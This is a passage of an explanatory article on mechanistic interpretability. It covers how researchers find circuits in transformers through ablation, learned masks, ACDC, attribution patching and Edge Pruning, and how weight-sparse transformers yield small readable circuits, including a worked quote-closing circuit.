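# Identifying a learned circuit in a neural network by training on a concrete target, and the problem of scale

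## Circuits, trained weights and concrete targets

A neural network turns an input into an output by multiplying and adding with a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes down the network's methods, and the same weights hold many of them. For example, a language model trained on program code can indent a loop, finish a variable's name and close a bracket. A circuit is the set of nodes and connections in a network that carries out one such behaviour. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute, first looked for circuits mostly by hand. Many now choose a concrete target, something the circuit must do or explain, and use numerical optimisation to find the parts. The weights of the network under study nearly always don't change during this search, and the training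 adjusts something added to the network.

### The transformer as a graph

Most of these networks are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation) and gives each token an embedding, which is a vector, or list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the computation as communication over a shared channel, the residual stream. Each token position has one vector, and every layer reads from it through a linear map and adds its result back in. The vector at any depth is therefore the original embedding plus everything earlier layers added. After the last layer, another linear map turns the vector into a score, or logit, for each possible next token, and the scores become probabilities.

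Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query at the current position, and a key and a value at that position and every earlier one. The match between the query and each key determines how much weight that position's value gets, and the head adds the weighted mix of values to the stream. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works within a single position. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function and writes the result back along its own direction.

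Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a head in layer 9 can read what layer 0 wrote without any layer in between processing it. Elhage and colleagues expressed this direct link exactly as a "virtual weight", the product of the earlier layer's output weights and the later layer's input weights. In the graph of a transformer, a node is a part, and an edge means that one part's output enters another's input. Edges therefore connect distant layers as well as neighbouring ones.

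Researchers choose how fine to make the nodes, and this choice greatly changes the size of the problem. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked with about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied five models of two to four billion parameters. The largest of the five graphs had 1,188 nodes when the nodes were whole heads and MLP blocks, but even the smallest had 229,376 when the nodes were single MLP neurons. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, used still finer nodes: single neurons, single channels inside an attention head, and single points where a layer reads or writes one coordinate of the stream. Each edge in their graphs is one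 nonzero weight.

One of their tasks will serve as a running example. A line of Python opens a string with a single or double quote, and the model must close it with the same type. To do this reliably, a model must carry the type of the opening quote to the position where the string ends. Naming a circuit for this task means claiming that a particular set of connected nodes registers the quote type, carries it forward and raises the score of the matching token, and that the rest of the network can be ignored. Gao and colleagues found a circuit for the task with only 12 nodes and 9 edges in a weight-sparse transformer, a network trained so that most of its weights are exactly zero.

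### Ablation

Ablation tests such a claim by removing a part's contribution. In the notation of *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), the output of a circuit C on input x is

F(x) = M(x | do(a = ã)) for every a outside C.

The full model M runs on x, with every activation a outside the circuit held at a substitute value ã. An activation is the value a node takes on a given input. The choice of ã matters. For example, a hypothetical neuron might take the value 6 inside double-quoted strings, 4 inside single-quoted strings and 0 outside strings.

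- Zero ablation sets it to 0. That value never occurs inside a string, so later layers receive a misleading signal as well as losing a true one.
- Mean ablation over an even mix of strings sets it to 5, which deletes the type of quote but keeps the fact that a string is open.
- An interchange, also called resample ablation or activation patching, takes the value from another input. If the twin prompt differs only in its opening quote, the neuron goes from 6 to 4, and a model that relies on it should shift towards the single quote.

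A mean also depends on the data it is taken over. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Every sentence of this type repeats one name, and a mean over such sentences would have preserved the information that a name repeats, so they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. Gao and colleagues average over all of their model's pretraining data.

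Edges can be ablated as well as nodes. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) ablates an edge by computing the destination node as if the source node were at zero or at its mean, while other nodes still receive the source's real value. There are many ways to ablate "everything outside the circuit", depending on the granularity, the substitute value, the token positions and the set of parts removed, and researchers dispute which is fair.

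### Measuring the damage

Some tests score only the right answer. The usual score is the cross-entropy loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Others compare the ablated model with the intact one over all tokens, by means of the KL divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · log( P(t) / Q(t) ),

where P is the intact model's distribution over next tokens t and Q is the circuit's. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as they separate. Say the full model gives 90% to the double quote and 10% to the single. A circuit that gives 60% and 40% has a divergence of about 0.23 (in natural logarithms). A circuit that gives 99% and 1% has a divergence of about 0.14, although its loss on the correct token is lower than the full model's own, 0.01 against 0.11. By the loss, this circuit is an improvement. By the KL divergence, it is a somewhat inaccurate copy.

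A circuit is sufficient if it still performs the behaviour when everything else is removed. Gao and colleagues test this by fixing all other nodes at their mean values and requiring a task loss of 0.15, or roughly 86% probability on the right token. A circuit is necessary if removing it alone ruins the behaviour. Because removing any large set of parts does some harm, Li and Subramani subtract the damage caused by ablating a random set with the same number and types of parts, and count only the excess as evidence that the circuit matters.

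Wang and colleagues called the first of these tests faithfulness. The word is better kept for a stronger claim, that the circuit computes the behaviour in the same way as the full model, which is also what Gao and colleagues mean by it. Equal outputs do not establish this. If a network has two separate copies of the quote-closing circuit, either of which can give the answer, then one copy is sufficient by itself, but removing it doesn't change the output because the other copy still works. GPT-2 small does something similar. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, the score gap between the two names fell by only 5%, because other heads copied it instead.

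They therefore added a completeness test. For any set K of nodes in the circuit, the circuit without K should perform about as well as the full model without K. There are too many such sets to test them all, so they tried a sample. Random sets and whole families of heads produced small discrepancies, but a greedy search found sets with discrepancies of up to 87% of the model's original score gap. They also tested minimality, meaning that every node in the circuit is needed. For each node, there should be some set K such that, once K is removed, also removing the node makes a clear difference. A backup head can pass this test even though ablating it alone does little. All 26 of Wang and colleagues' heads passed, some by as little as 1% of the original score gap.

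### Why one computation is hard to cut out

It is hard to read a circuit directly off the weights of a dense model, an ordinary network in which almost all weights are nonzero, because each neuron connects to nearly every coordinate of the stream. The model also has more features to store than dimensions to store them in, where a feature is a property of the input that the network represents. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover it. When features were rare enough, the networks stored more of them than they had dimensions, which is called superposition.

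Three features in two neurons are enough to see how it works. Let f1 be "this string opened with a double quote", f2 "this line is inside a loop" and f3 "this file imports a library". The network gives each feature a direction, the three directions 120 degrees apart:

f1 = (1, 0), f2 = (−0.5, 0.87), f3 = (−0.5, −0.87).

To read a feature back, the network takes the dot product of the two neurons' values with that feature's direction and sets any negative result to zero. If only f1 is present, the neurons hold (1, 0) and the raw readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become 1, 0, 0, so the network recovers f1 exactly. If f1 and f2 are both present, the neurons hold (0.5, 0.87) and the result is 0.5, 0.5, 0, which identifies the right features but at half strength. If all three are present, their directions cancel and every reading is zero. But if each feature occurs independently on 5% of inputs,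 these errors are rare, because two or more features are present only about 0.7% of the time, compared with about 13.5% for exactly one.

Setting the first neuron to zero erases the quote feature, f1, completely, but it also lowers the readings of f2 and f3 from 1 to 0.75. Choosing a better direction does not help, since the first neuron already lies exactly along f1. Because the directions of f2 and f3 add up to the reverse of f1, no linear edit of these two neurons can erase f1 and leave both of the others unchanged. In the toy network, deleting the weights that write f1 removes it without affecting the others, because the input supplies each feature separately. Inside a real network, the previous layer has already packed its features together, so one weight is used for many of them.

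Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how far the toy results carry over to real networks. Crowding is still likely in transformers because neurons far outnumber the dimensions of the stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues had earlier estimated a ratio of about 100 to 1 for the layers below the midpoint of a 50-layer model. Computing with packed features is also harder than storing them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, cites a proof that, for certain families of sparse logical tasks, a fixed-depth network that can compute every task in the family needs more width than a layer that only stores the answers.

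Li and Subramani's measurements on language models fit this picture, though they do not prove it. When the nodes were heads and MLP blocks, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by an average of only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits did, depending on how they scored the nodes. Two tasks may use the same block but different neurons inside it. When the nodes were neurons, the circuits were specific to their tasks but no longer stable across examples of the same task. Neurons that appeared in the circuits of at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit.

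### What the search aims at

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) notes that a network's parameters form a single vector with no obvious division into parts. Searching for one computation therefore requires some outside standard, and the methods differ mainly in which standard they use.

A task loss is the most direct target. The researcher collects prompts with known right answers, such as open strings and their correct closing quotes, and attaches a mask to the network, a set of numbers that determine which nodes or edges stay. Training adjusts the mask to lower the task loss plus a penalty on the number of parts kept, while the network's weights stay frozen. Gao and colleagues also have a variant for dense models. They train a second, weight-sparse model to match the frozen dense model layer by layer, then apply the mask to the sparse model.

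The target can also be a set of inputs without answers, such as lines of code that contain open strings. The frozen network's own outputs on these inputs are then the standard. Parameter decomposition trains simple pieces that must add up to the original weights, and it favours solutions in which any one input needs only a few pieces. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, restrict this to inputs of interest and let one large catch-all piece handle all other data. Matching the network's outputs is more demanding than a task loss, because the pieces have to account for everything the network predicts on the lines of code, including indentation.

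The researcher can also start from a hypothesised algorithm with its intermediate quantities spelled out. In the quote example, the algorithm sets T to the type of the opening quote, then outputs a closing quote of type T. The researcher then looks for where the network represents T. A common approach is to train a rotation of the activations at some layer so that a few of the rotated coordinates encode T, again with the network frozen. To test the result with an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the model on a single-quoted string and replaces those coordinates with their values from a double-quoted one. If the hypothesis is right, the model should now close with a double quote.

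A good guess at a network's algorithm can still be wrong about what information its parts pass along. Wang and colleagues began with a simple algorithm for the name task: list the names, drop any that is repeated, and output the one left. This gives the right answers, but the heads responsible for dropping the repeated name mainly pass along the position where it first occurred and, to a lesser degree, the name itself.

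### Ground-truth circuits

Each of these searches will return a result whether or not it is correct, so researchers would like to test them on a network with a ground-truth circuit. Such a circuit is known in advance because somebody built or trained the network to contain it. Ordinary trained models do not come with a known circuit. Their training scores only the outputs, the data contains no labels for what each weight should do, and different arrangements of weights can produce the same text.

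Conmy and colleagues used two substitutes. For some tests, they used a tool called tracr to translate short programs, such as one that reverses a list, into the weights of tiny transformers. For ordinary language models, they used circuits that earlier researchers, including Wang and colleagues, had worked out by hand, and counted how many of the same edges an automatic method found. A circuit worked out by hand is a weaker standard because it may be incomplete, as the greedy search had suggested for the name task. If an automatic method returns an edge that is not in the circuit, the edge may be a mistake or something the researchers missed.

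## Learning a mask over heads, neurons and edges

There are about 10⁴³ ways to choose which of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads to keep, and far more ways to choose among its 32,000 edges, so nobody can test them all. A mask replaces each yes-or-no choice with a number between 0 and 1. A small change in one of these numbers makes a small change in the output, so a computer can calculate the gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to each number) and adjust all the numbers together.

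### Training a mask

Take the quote example again. The researcher collects lines of code with an open string and pairs each with a twin that differs only in its opening quote. The procedure is then:

1. Freeze the network's weights.
2. Attach a gate z to each part. If the part's activation is a on the prompt and ã on the twin, the rest of the network receives z·a + (1 − z)·ã. An open gate (z = 1) passes the true value, and a closed gate (z = 0) performs an interchange.
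3. Run a batch of prompts through the gated network and compute the loss.
4. Adjust the gates, and only the gates, along the gradient. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times.
5. Round every gate to 0 or 1. The parts with open gates are the circuit.
6. Run the rounded circuit on new prompts and measure how well it does.

The loss in step 3 has two terms:

loss = D(P‖Q) + λ · (expected number of open gates).

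The first term is the KL divergence between the intact model's output P and the gated model's output Q. The second adds λ for each part whose gate is open. At λ = 0.01, for example, closing a gate lowers the loss if it raises the divergence by less than 0.01.

Some researchers use a task loss instead of the divergence. Conmy and colleagues advise against this because the search can return a circuit that does the task better than the model it came from. On the name task, some circuits they found this way had a score gap above 15, compared with about 4 for the intact model.

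Rounding the gates in step 5 can undo some of the training. Section 1's hypothetical neuron had the value 6 inside double-quoted strings and 4 inside single-quoted ones. A gate of 0.5 blends these and passes on 5 for both, a value the neuron never takes inside a string. Later layers may happen to respond to 5 in a helpful way, and rounding the gate removes that benefit. So it is better for the gates to spend most of the training at exactly 0 or 1.

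A penalty on the sum of the gates would work against this. It would keep pushing down the gates of useful parts, because lowering a gate from 1 to 0.9 would always reduce the penalty. A penalty on the number of open gates is the same at 0.9 as at 1. But that number jumps as a gate leaves zero and is flat everywhere else, so it has no slope for training to follow. There are two standard ways around this problem.

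### Two ways to train a yes-or-no gate

The first comes from *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017), which presents a method for deleting weights from a network during training. The gate is random and follows the hard concrete distribution. "Concrete" here is the name of a probability distribution and is unrelated to a concrete target.

Each gate has one trained number, log α. On every pass, the computer draws a random u between 0 and 1 and calculates

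s = sigmoid( (log u − log(1 − u) + log α) / β )

s̄ = s · (ζ − γ) + γ

z = min(1, max(0, s̄)).

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The temperature β controls how strongly s concentrates near 0 and 1. The second line stretches the range to run from γ, slightly below 0, to ζ, slightly above 1. The third line sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so the gate can be exactly 0 or exactly 1.

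With β = 2/3, γ = −0.1, ζ = 1.1 and log α = 2, a draw of u = 0.5 gives s = 0.95, which stretches to 1.04 and clips to a gate of 1. A draw of u = 0.1 gives a gate of 0.41, and u = 0.02 gives exactly 0.

Although each draw is random, the probability that the gate is nonzero has a simple formula:

P(z ≠ 0) = sigmoid( log α − β · log(−γ/ζ) ).

With the same settings, β · log(−γ/ζ) is about −1.6. A gate with log α = 2 is nonzero with probability sigmoid(3.6), or about 0.97, and a gate with log α = −3 is nonzero with probability sigmoid(−1.4), or about 0.20. The sum of these probabilities over all gates is the expected number of open gates. It changes smoothly with log α, so it can serve as the penalty.

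The randomness also lets training reopen a gate that is usually closed. When clipping holds a gate at 0, a small change in log α leaves it at 0, so the first term of the loss has zero gradient with respect to log α. At log α = −3 this happens on about 80% of passes. On about 19% the gate lands strictly between 0 and 1, and on those passes the gradient can raise log α if the network needs the part.

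The other device is the straight-through estimator. The network always runs with hard gates, each set to 1 if its trained number is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The slope of this step is zero almost everywhere, so the true gradient would never change the number. The gradient calculation therefore replaces the step's slope with that of a smooth function, such as the sigmoid, or with 1.

Training therefore always runs a real circuit, not a blend. But the gradient is biased, as Louizos and colleagues point out, because it leaves out the step. Suppose the loss depends on one gate as (z − 0.6)². The loss is 0.16 when the gate is open (z = 1) and 0.36 when it is closed (z = 0), so the gate should stay open. But the slope at z = 1 is positive, so the update pushes the gate towards closing. Once the gate has closed, the slope is negative and the update pushes it towards opening again.

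### The indirect object identification task

Nearly everyone who proposes such a method tests it on indirect object identification (IOI), the name task from Wang and colleagues. The repeated name is the subject of the last clause, and the correct name is that clause's indirect object. The score gap is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one.

The hand-made circuit includes three groups of heads that come up repeatedly: name mover heads, which copy a name to the output; S-inhibition heads (S for subject), which stop the name movers from copying the repeated name; and negative name movers, which lower the score of the right answer. Conmy and colleagues wrote the whole circuit out as a graph with 1,041 edges. This circuit is the usual reference, but it only approximates the model. With all other edges ablated, its score gap was 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the intact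 model, and its KL divergence from the model was 0.44.

Results also depend on the prompts. Conmy and colleagues used 50 prompts built on one sentence template, while later researchers often use 30 templates. Researchers usually test two other tasks alongside IOI. In the greater-than task, the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1743 to 17" and should prefer the numbers from 44 to 99. In the gendered pronoun task, it completes "So Evan is a really great friend, isn't" with "he".

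### Searching without training

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), the main algorithm in Conmy and colleagues' paper, removes edges one at a time, working back from the output to the input. At each node, it ablates each incoming edge in turn by replacing the edge's value with its value on a corrupted prompt. If this raises the KL divergence from the intact model by less than a threshold τ, ACDC removes the edge permanently, and otherwise it keeps the edge.

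On IOI with τ = 0.0575, ACDC returned nine heads. All nine belonged to the hand-made circuit, and together they could do the task, but none was a negative name mover. With τ lowered to about 0.004, ACDC found negative name movers, and its 443-edge graph also contained several heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported. When Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on the score gap instead of the KL divergence, it missed the negative heads at every threshold. This is expected, because deleting a head that lowers the right answer's score widens the gap. A mask trained on a task loss misses such heads for the same reason.

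ACDC is greedy and never revisits a decision. If a network has two copies of the quote-closing circuit, ACDC can delete the first copy it tests without damage and then has to keep the other, so the order of testing decides which copy appears in the result. Conmy and colleagues saw the order change the outcome in one of their experiments. ACDC also has to run the model for every edge it tests, which is too slow for large graphs.

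Edge attribution patching, or EAP, estimates all these effects at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy introduced it in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023). In the form given by Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, the score of an edge from node u to node v is

score(u→v) = (a_u − ã_u) · ∂m/∂x_v.

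The first factor is the difference between u's output on the prompt and on its twin. The second is the slope of the chosen measure m, such as the score gap, with respect to v's input. Two forward runs and one backward run are enough to compute both factors. The researcher then ranks the edges by the size of their scores and keeps the highest.

The estimate assumes that the slope is constant from a to ã, and it can be badly wrong when the slope changes. Suppose the score gap rises by 1 for each unit of the quote neuron's value up to 5, and is flat above that. Moving the neuron from 6 to 4 then lowers the gap by 1. But the slope at 6 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

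A variant called EAP-IG (IG for integrated gradients) averages the slope over several points between the two values. With five points, at 4.4, 4.8, 5.2, 5.6 and 6, the slopes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Multiplying their average, 0.4, by the difference of 2 gives a score of 0.8, close to the true effect. The method requires one gradient computation per point.

Both versions score each edge while all the others are intact, so they don't account for which other edges will be missing from the final circuit. In the network with two copies of a circuit, each copy's edges may look useless because the other copy compensates for their removal. Mask training can do better here in principle, because once one copy's gates have closed, the gradient shows that the other copy matters.

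### Masks on nodes and masks on edges

Mask training came to circuit research from work on probing. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) searched for a small part of a language model from which a simple classifier, or probe, could still read linguistic information. Conmy and colleagues adapted this subnetwork probing to find circuits. They dropped the probe, used KL divergence as the target, and had closed gates pass on corrupted activations instead of zeros. The gates were on nodes, such as heads and MLP blocks, and an edge counted as part of the circuit if both of the nodes it connected were kept.

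ACDC and subnetwork probing can be compared by how well each separates the edges of a circuit found by hand from the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On IOI, ACDC reached 0.87 and subnetwork probing 0.82. When both optimised the score gap instead of the KL divergence, ACDC fell to 0.59 and subnetwork probing to 0.71. At this stage, neither training a mask nor greedy search was clearly better.

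A node gate is a blunt tool, because it opens or closes a head for every later part that reads from it. Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, puts a gate on each connection instead. An ordinary transformer does not allow this directly, since every part reads the same running sum in the residual stream. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore keep the outputs of all earlier parts in a list, and give each part i its own mixture of them:

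input to i = Σ [ z_ji · a_j + (1 − z_ji) · ã_j ], summed over all earlier parts j.

A late attention head can then read the true quote type from an early head while an MLP block reads the twin's value from the same early head. The list uses a lot of memory.

They use hard concrete gates, although their formula applies the temperature only to the random part and not to log α, so values of log α do not carry over from Louizos and colleagues. They also replace the fixed price λ with a target. If s is the fraction of edges currently closed and t is the target fraction, the penalty is

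λ₁ · (t − s) + λ₂ · (t − s)².

Training adjusts the gates to lower the loss and λ₁ and λ₂ to raise it, so the pressure to close edges grows for as long as s is below t. The target t rises steadily from zero during training. Because s usually settles a little below t, Bhaskar and colleagues recommend a final target above 1, even though s can never reach it.

With edge gates alone, training tended to stall with too many edges still open. The method therefore adds a second set of gates on the nodes, and an edge survives only if its own gate and the gate of the node it comes from are both open. Closing a node's gate removes all of its outgoing edges at once.

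On IOI with 30 templates, Edge Pruning matched the KL divergence of the next-best method's circuit with 2.65 times fewer edges. It also clearly outperformed ACDC and EAP on greater-than. On pronouns and on IOI with a single template, it did about as well as they did for large circuits and better for small ones. Bhaskar and colleagues tested the circuits on held-out prompts, whereas earlier researchers had usually searched and tested on the same prompts. Testing on held-out prompts matters more for a trained mask than for most methods, because a mask with tens of thousands of gates can easily overfit 200 training prompts.

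### Changing what a closed gate passes on

In Edge Pruning, a closed edge still carries the twin prompt's value, which includes nearly everything about the sentence except the detail that changed. The circuit may depend on this background. Yu, Niu and colleagues designed DiscoGP (2025) to find subgraphs, which they call sheaves, that work without it, so its closed edges pass on zero.

In DiscoGP, as Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe it in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, each edge has a trained number l. The method adds random noise to l, applies a sigmoid and rounds the result to 0 or 1, using a straight-through estimator for the gradient. The noise has the same distribution as in the hard concrete gate. The main difference is that the hard concrete gate stretches and clips the sigmoid's output instead of rounding it. The penalty is the average of sigmoid(l) over all edges. DiscoGP can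 also mask individual weights, but Chen and colleagues used only the edge masks.

One sheaf that Chen and colleagues found for IOI with this approach has 1,158 edges, or 3.6% of the total, and gives the right name on every test prompt. The edges outside it give the right name only 46% of the time, which is about chance. This is an excellent result by the usual standards, but they also found a second sheaf that does equally well with almost entirely different edges.

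Zero is an unnatural value for many parts, as with the neuron in the first section. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability*, also optimise the substitute value, giving each removed part the constant that minimises the ablated model's loss. In the quote example, this constant is the same for every prompt, so it could not reveal the type of the opening quote, but it could signal to later layers that a string is open. The loss can't be higher than with zero or mean ablation on the same data, because zero and the mean are among the constants available.

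### Gates at several levels

Edge masks become unwieldy when the nodes are neurons, because the number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) return to gates on nodes, placing them on whole attention and MLP blocks, single heads, and single neurons inside both kinds of block. They train all the gates in one run, then keep each gate whose log α is greater than β · log(−γ/ζ), which means it is more likely than not to be nonzero. Closing a block's gate also removes everything inside the block.

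Their loss combines the KL divergence, the count of open gates and a task term. The task term is zero once the right answer leads the wrong one by a set margin. They compared the result with three other methods on GPT-2 small, using IOI with 30 templates:

| Method | Heads removed | First-layer MLP neurons removed | KL divergence | Score gap | Right name preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 19% | 0% | 2.45 | −0.18 | 0% |
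| Edge Pruning | 43% | 0% | 0.17 | 3.62 | 95.2% |
| DiscoGP | 59% | 0% | 6.69 | 8.75 | 93.1% |
| Node pruning | 76% | 74% | 0.47 | 5.01 | 95.8% |

Three of the methods get the right name about equally often, but their circuits differ greatly in how closely they match the model's outputs. Edge Pruning's circuit is closest to the model's full output distribution. DiscoGP's has by far the largest score gap and the largest divergence, partly because this test replaces missing parts with zeros in DiscoGP and with corrupted activations in the other methods. Haider and colleagues say this difference limits the comparison. Node pruning is in between. Its task term rewards a clear lead for the right name, which may explain why its score gap is larger than Edge Pruning's.

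The zeros for neurons also need careful interpretation. Edge Pruning treats an MLP block as a single node, and Haider and colleagues count a node as removed only if it has no edges left, so one surviving edge keeps every neuron in the block. It is fair to conclude that Edge Pruning, unlike node pruning, can't select individual neurons within an MLP block. But Edge Pruning does identify connections between nodes, whereas a list of surviving neurons doesn't show which of them exchange information.

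Node pruning's smaller circuit has a higher divergence than Edge Pruning's, but the gap varies by task. On the pronoun task, the divergence was 0.34 for node pruning and 0.07 for Edge Pruning. On the greater-than task, it was 0.048 and 0.044, although node pruning kept only nine of the 144 heads. Most of what the edge mask kept for greater-than therefore seems to have been unnecessary.

### Shortlisting edges by attribution

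Attribution is fast and mask training is more careful, so it makes sense to run attribution first and then mask training. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) first scores every edge with EAP and discards those with very low scores. It then converts the remaining scores into starting values of log α and runs Edge Pruning.

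The hybrid was tested only on IOI in GPT-2 small. With about 94% of edges removed, the hybrid took 1,579 seconds, Edge Pruning took 2,921 and EAP took 4. The hybrid's circuit was almost as good as Edge Pruning's, with a KL divergence of 0.188 against 0.190 and a score gap of 3.42 against 3.48. Differences this small could easily come from the choice of training prompts.

The S-inhibition heads show what the second stage adds. They affect the answer only through the name movers, and EAP gives them low individual scores and drops some of them at high sparsity. Gu and colleagues set EAP's cut-off low enough to include these heads, and Edge Pruning then kept them. The cut-off matters because Edge Pruning works only within EAP's shortlist, but Gu and colleagues did not tune it.

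EAP's circuit also did much better here than in Haider and colleagues' test, with a score gap of 3.13 compared with −0.18, although both tests used GPT-2 small and IOI prompts with many templates. One poor score for EAP is therefore weak evidence against attribution in general.

### Where a trained mask does worse

Attribution methods did best in a comparison by Seth and colleagues. They ran six methods on IOI in GPT-2 small, with whole heads and MLP blocks as nodes, and counted how many of 15 well-known IOI heads were among each method's 15 top-ranked nodes. The attribution methods EAP and EAP-IG each found nine. IBCircuit, which trains a mask, found five, and ACDC found two.

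They also measured how much of the score gap each circuit restored when the parts outside it took their corrupted values. EAP and EAP-IG restored all of it, and IBCircuit restored about half. When they set the outside parts to zero instead, EAP scored 0.88, IBCircuit 0.71 and EAP-IG 0.70.

These numbers come from one random seed. The test also forced every method to return the same number of nodes, which doesn't suit ACDC, because that method sets its own number of edges. IBCircuit also trains without corrupted prompts. An edge mask such as Edge Pruning's is trained with a corrupted version of every prompt, which shows directly which parts respond to the change of name. Training without this information makes IBCircuit useful when no good corrupted prompts exist, but puts it at a disadvantage on a task like IOI, where they are easy to write.

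## Training a sparse model and linking it to a dense one

The methods in the previous section all search a network trained only to perform well, and even a perfect search may return a circuit too large to read. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained weight-sparse transformers, whose circuits are easier to read. They published this work in November 2025, along with a first attempt to link one of these transformers to a dense model so that the sparse model could help explain it.

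### Keeping only the largest weights

Most of their models have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 channels, and learn to predict the next token of Python code. Each training step has two parts:

1. AdamW, a standard optimiser, updates all the weights along the gradient.
2. In each matrix, the weights with the largest absolute values stay and the others become zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction.

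The sparsest models keep about 1 weight in 1,000, so a matrix with a million entries has about a thousand connections left. A zeroed weight still receives gradients, and it returns if a single update makes it larger than the smallest weight kept.

Training starts with all the weights in use and steadily reduces the number in use over the first half of the run. For the largest and sparsest models, Gao and colleagues got better results by extending this to 80% of the run. They also leave each neuron and attention channel at least four nonzero weights, because a neuron that loses its connections tends to stay dead. They also tried the hard concrete gate from the previous section on the weights, but it gave a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity.

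The limit also applies to embeddings and biases, but not to a dense table that adds a fixed score to each possible next token based only on the current token. With this table, the sparse weights don't have to store common token pairs. A milder rule sets about three quarters of the activations at each node location to zero.

### Circuits sixteen times smaller

To measure how readable the models are, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 Python tasks, each with two possible next tokens. One task is to close a quote. In another, a variable starts as either a set or a string, and the model must continue with ".add" for a set or "+=" for a string. For each task they trained a mask on the nodes, using a straight-through estimator, and took the smallest circuit that reached the target task loss of 0.15. The search is sensitive to its settings, so they ran 256 pruning jobs for each model on each task.

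They set the nodes outside the circuit to their means instead of using interchanges, which swap in values from a twin prompt. They did this because both twins in the set-or-string task use the same variable name, so with interchanges the search would miss the part of the circuit that copies the name. In early experiments, interchanges made good scores easier to get, but the circuits were unsatisfying.

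A sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average than those of a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Ablating the sparse model's circuits while leaving the rest of the model intact badly damaged performance on the tasks, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

Gao and colleagues measure circuit size mainly by the number of edges. A dense model has an edge between almost any two nodes that can connect, so some of the difference in circuit size follows directly from the sparse model having fewer weights. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, counted nodes instead. Sparse models still had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and the result on the third was weaker. Drori also found evidence that the models do not really use some of these circuits.

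Sparsity reduces a model's capability, which Gao and colleagues measure by the pretraining loss. Zeroing more weights while keeping the total number fixed makes the circuits smaller but raises the loss. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes the circuits smaller and lowers the loss. A million connections can form many more patterns among a billion possible positions than among ten million. The wider model also has fewer connections per neuron, which makes each neuron easier to trace. Training on more text also lowered the loss, but it generally made the circuits larger.

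### How the model closes a quote

Small circuits can still be hard to understand, so Gao and colleagues worked through three by hand, which took about a day each. They chose tasks that looked simple. The cleanest of the three circuits closes quotes and has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

The first MLP layer reads the opening token and writes to two channels of the residual stream. One is a quote detector, which is positive for both types of quote. The other is a type classifier, which is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. An attention head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. The head's query at the last token has the same positive value regardless of the text.

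As a made-up example, suppose the match between query and key is 8 at the opening quote and 0 at each of 20 other tokens. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the match, so the quote gets e⁸ / (e⁸ + 20), or about 99% of the attention. The head then copies the quote's type to the end of the string as about +0.99 for a double quote or −0.99 for a single one. A positive value raises the score of a closing double quote, and a negative value raises the score of a closing single quote.

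Treating the query as constant is a good but not exact approximation outside the task. Fixing the query at one value throughout the pretraining data raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147.

The two MLP neurons and two attention channels in this description have 41 edges, of which the circuit uses 9. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that somebody could have found the circuit by following the edges, without any prompts about quotes. On the pretraining data, one node from the circuit is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. They picked this node because it was unusually clean, and others in the circuit respond to several things.

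### Counting brackets, and a prediction from the circuit

In the bracket task, the model must close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two. The circuit does this in three steps:

1. Opening brackets activate a detector, which becomes a value channel in a layer 2 attention head.
2. That head has almost no query and the same key everywhere, so it spreads its attention evenly over the context. Its output is the average of the detector over all tokens so far, which serves as the list's depth.
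3. A head in layer 4 uses the depth as its query. This head has an attention sink, a constant term that absorbs its attention unless the query is strong enough. Only nested lists pass this threshold, and the head then raises the score of the double bracket.

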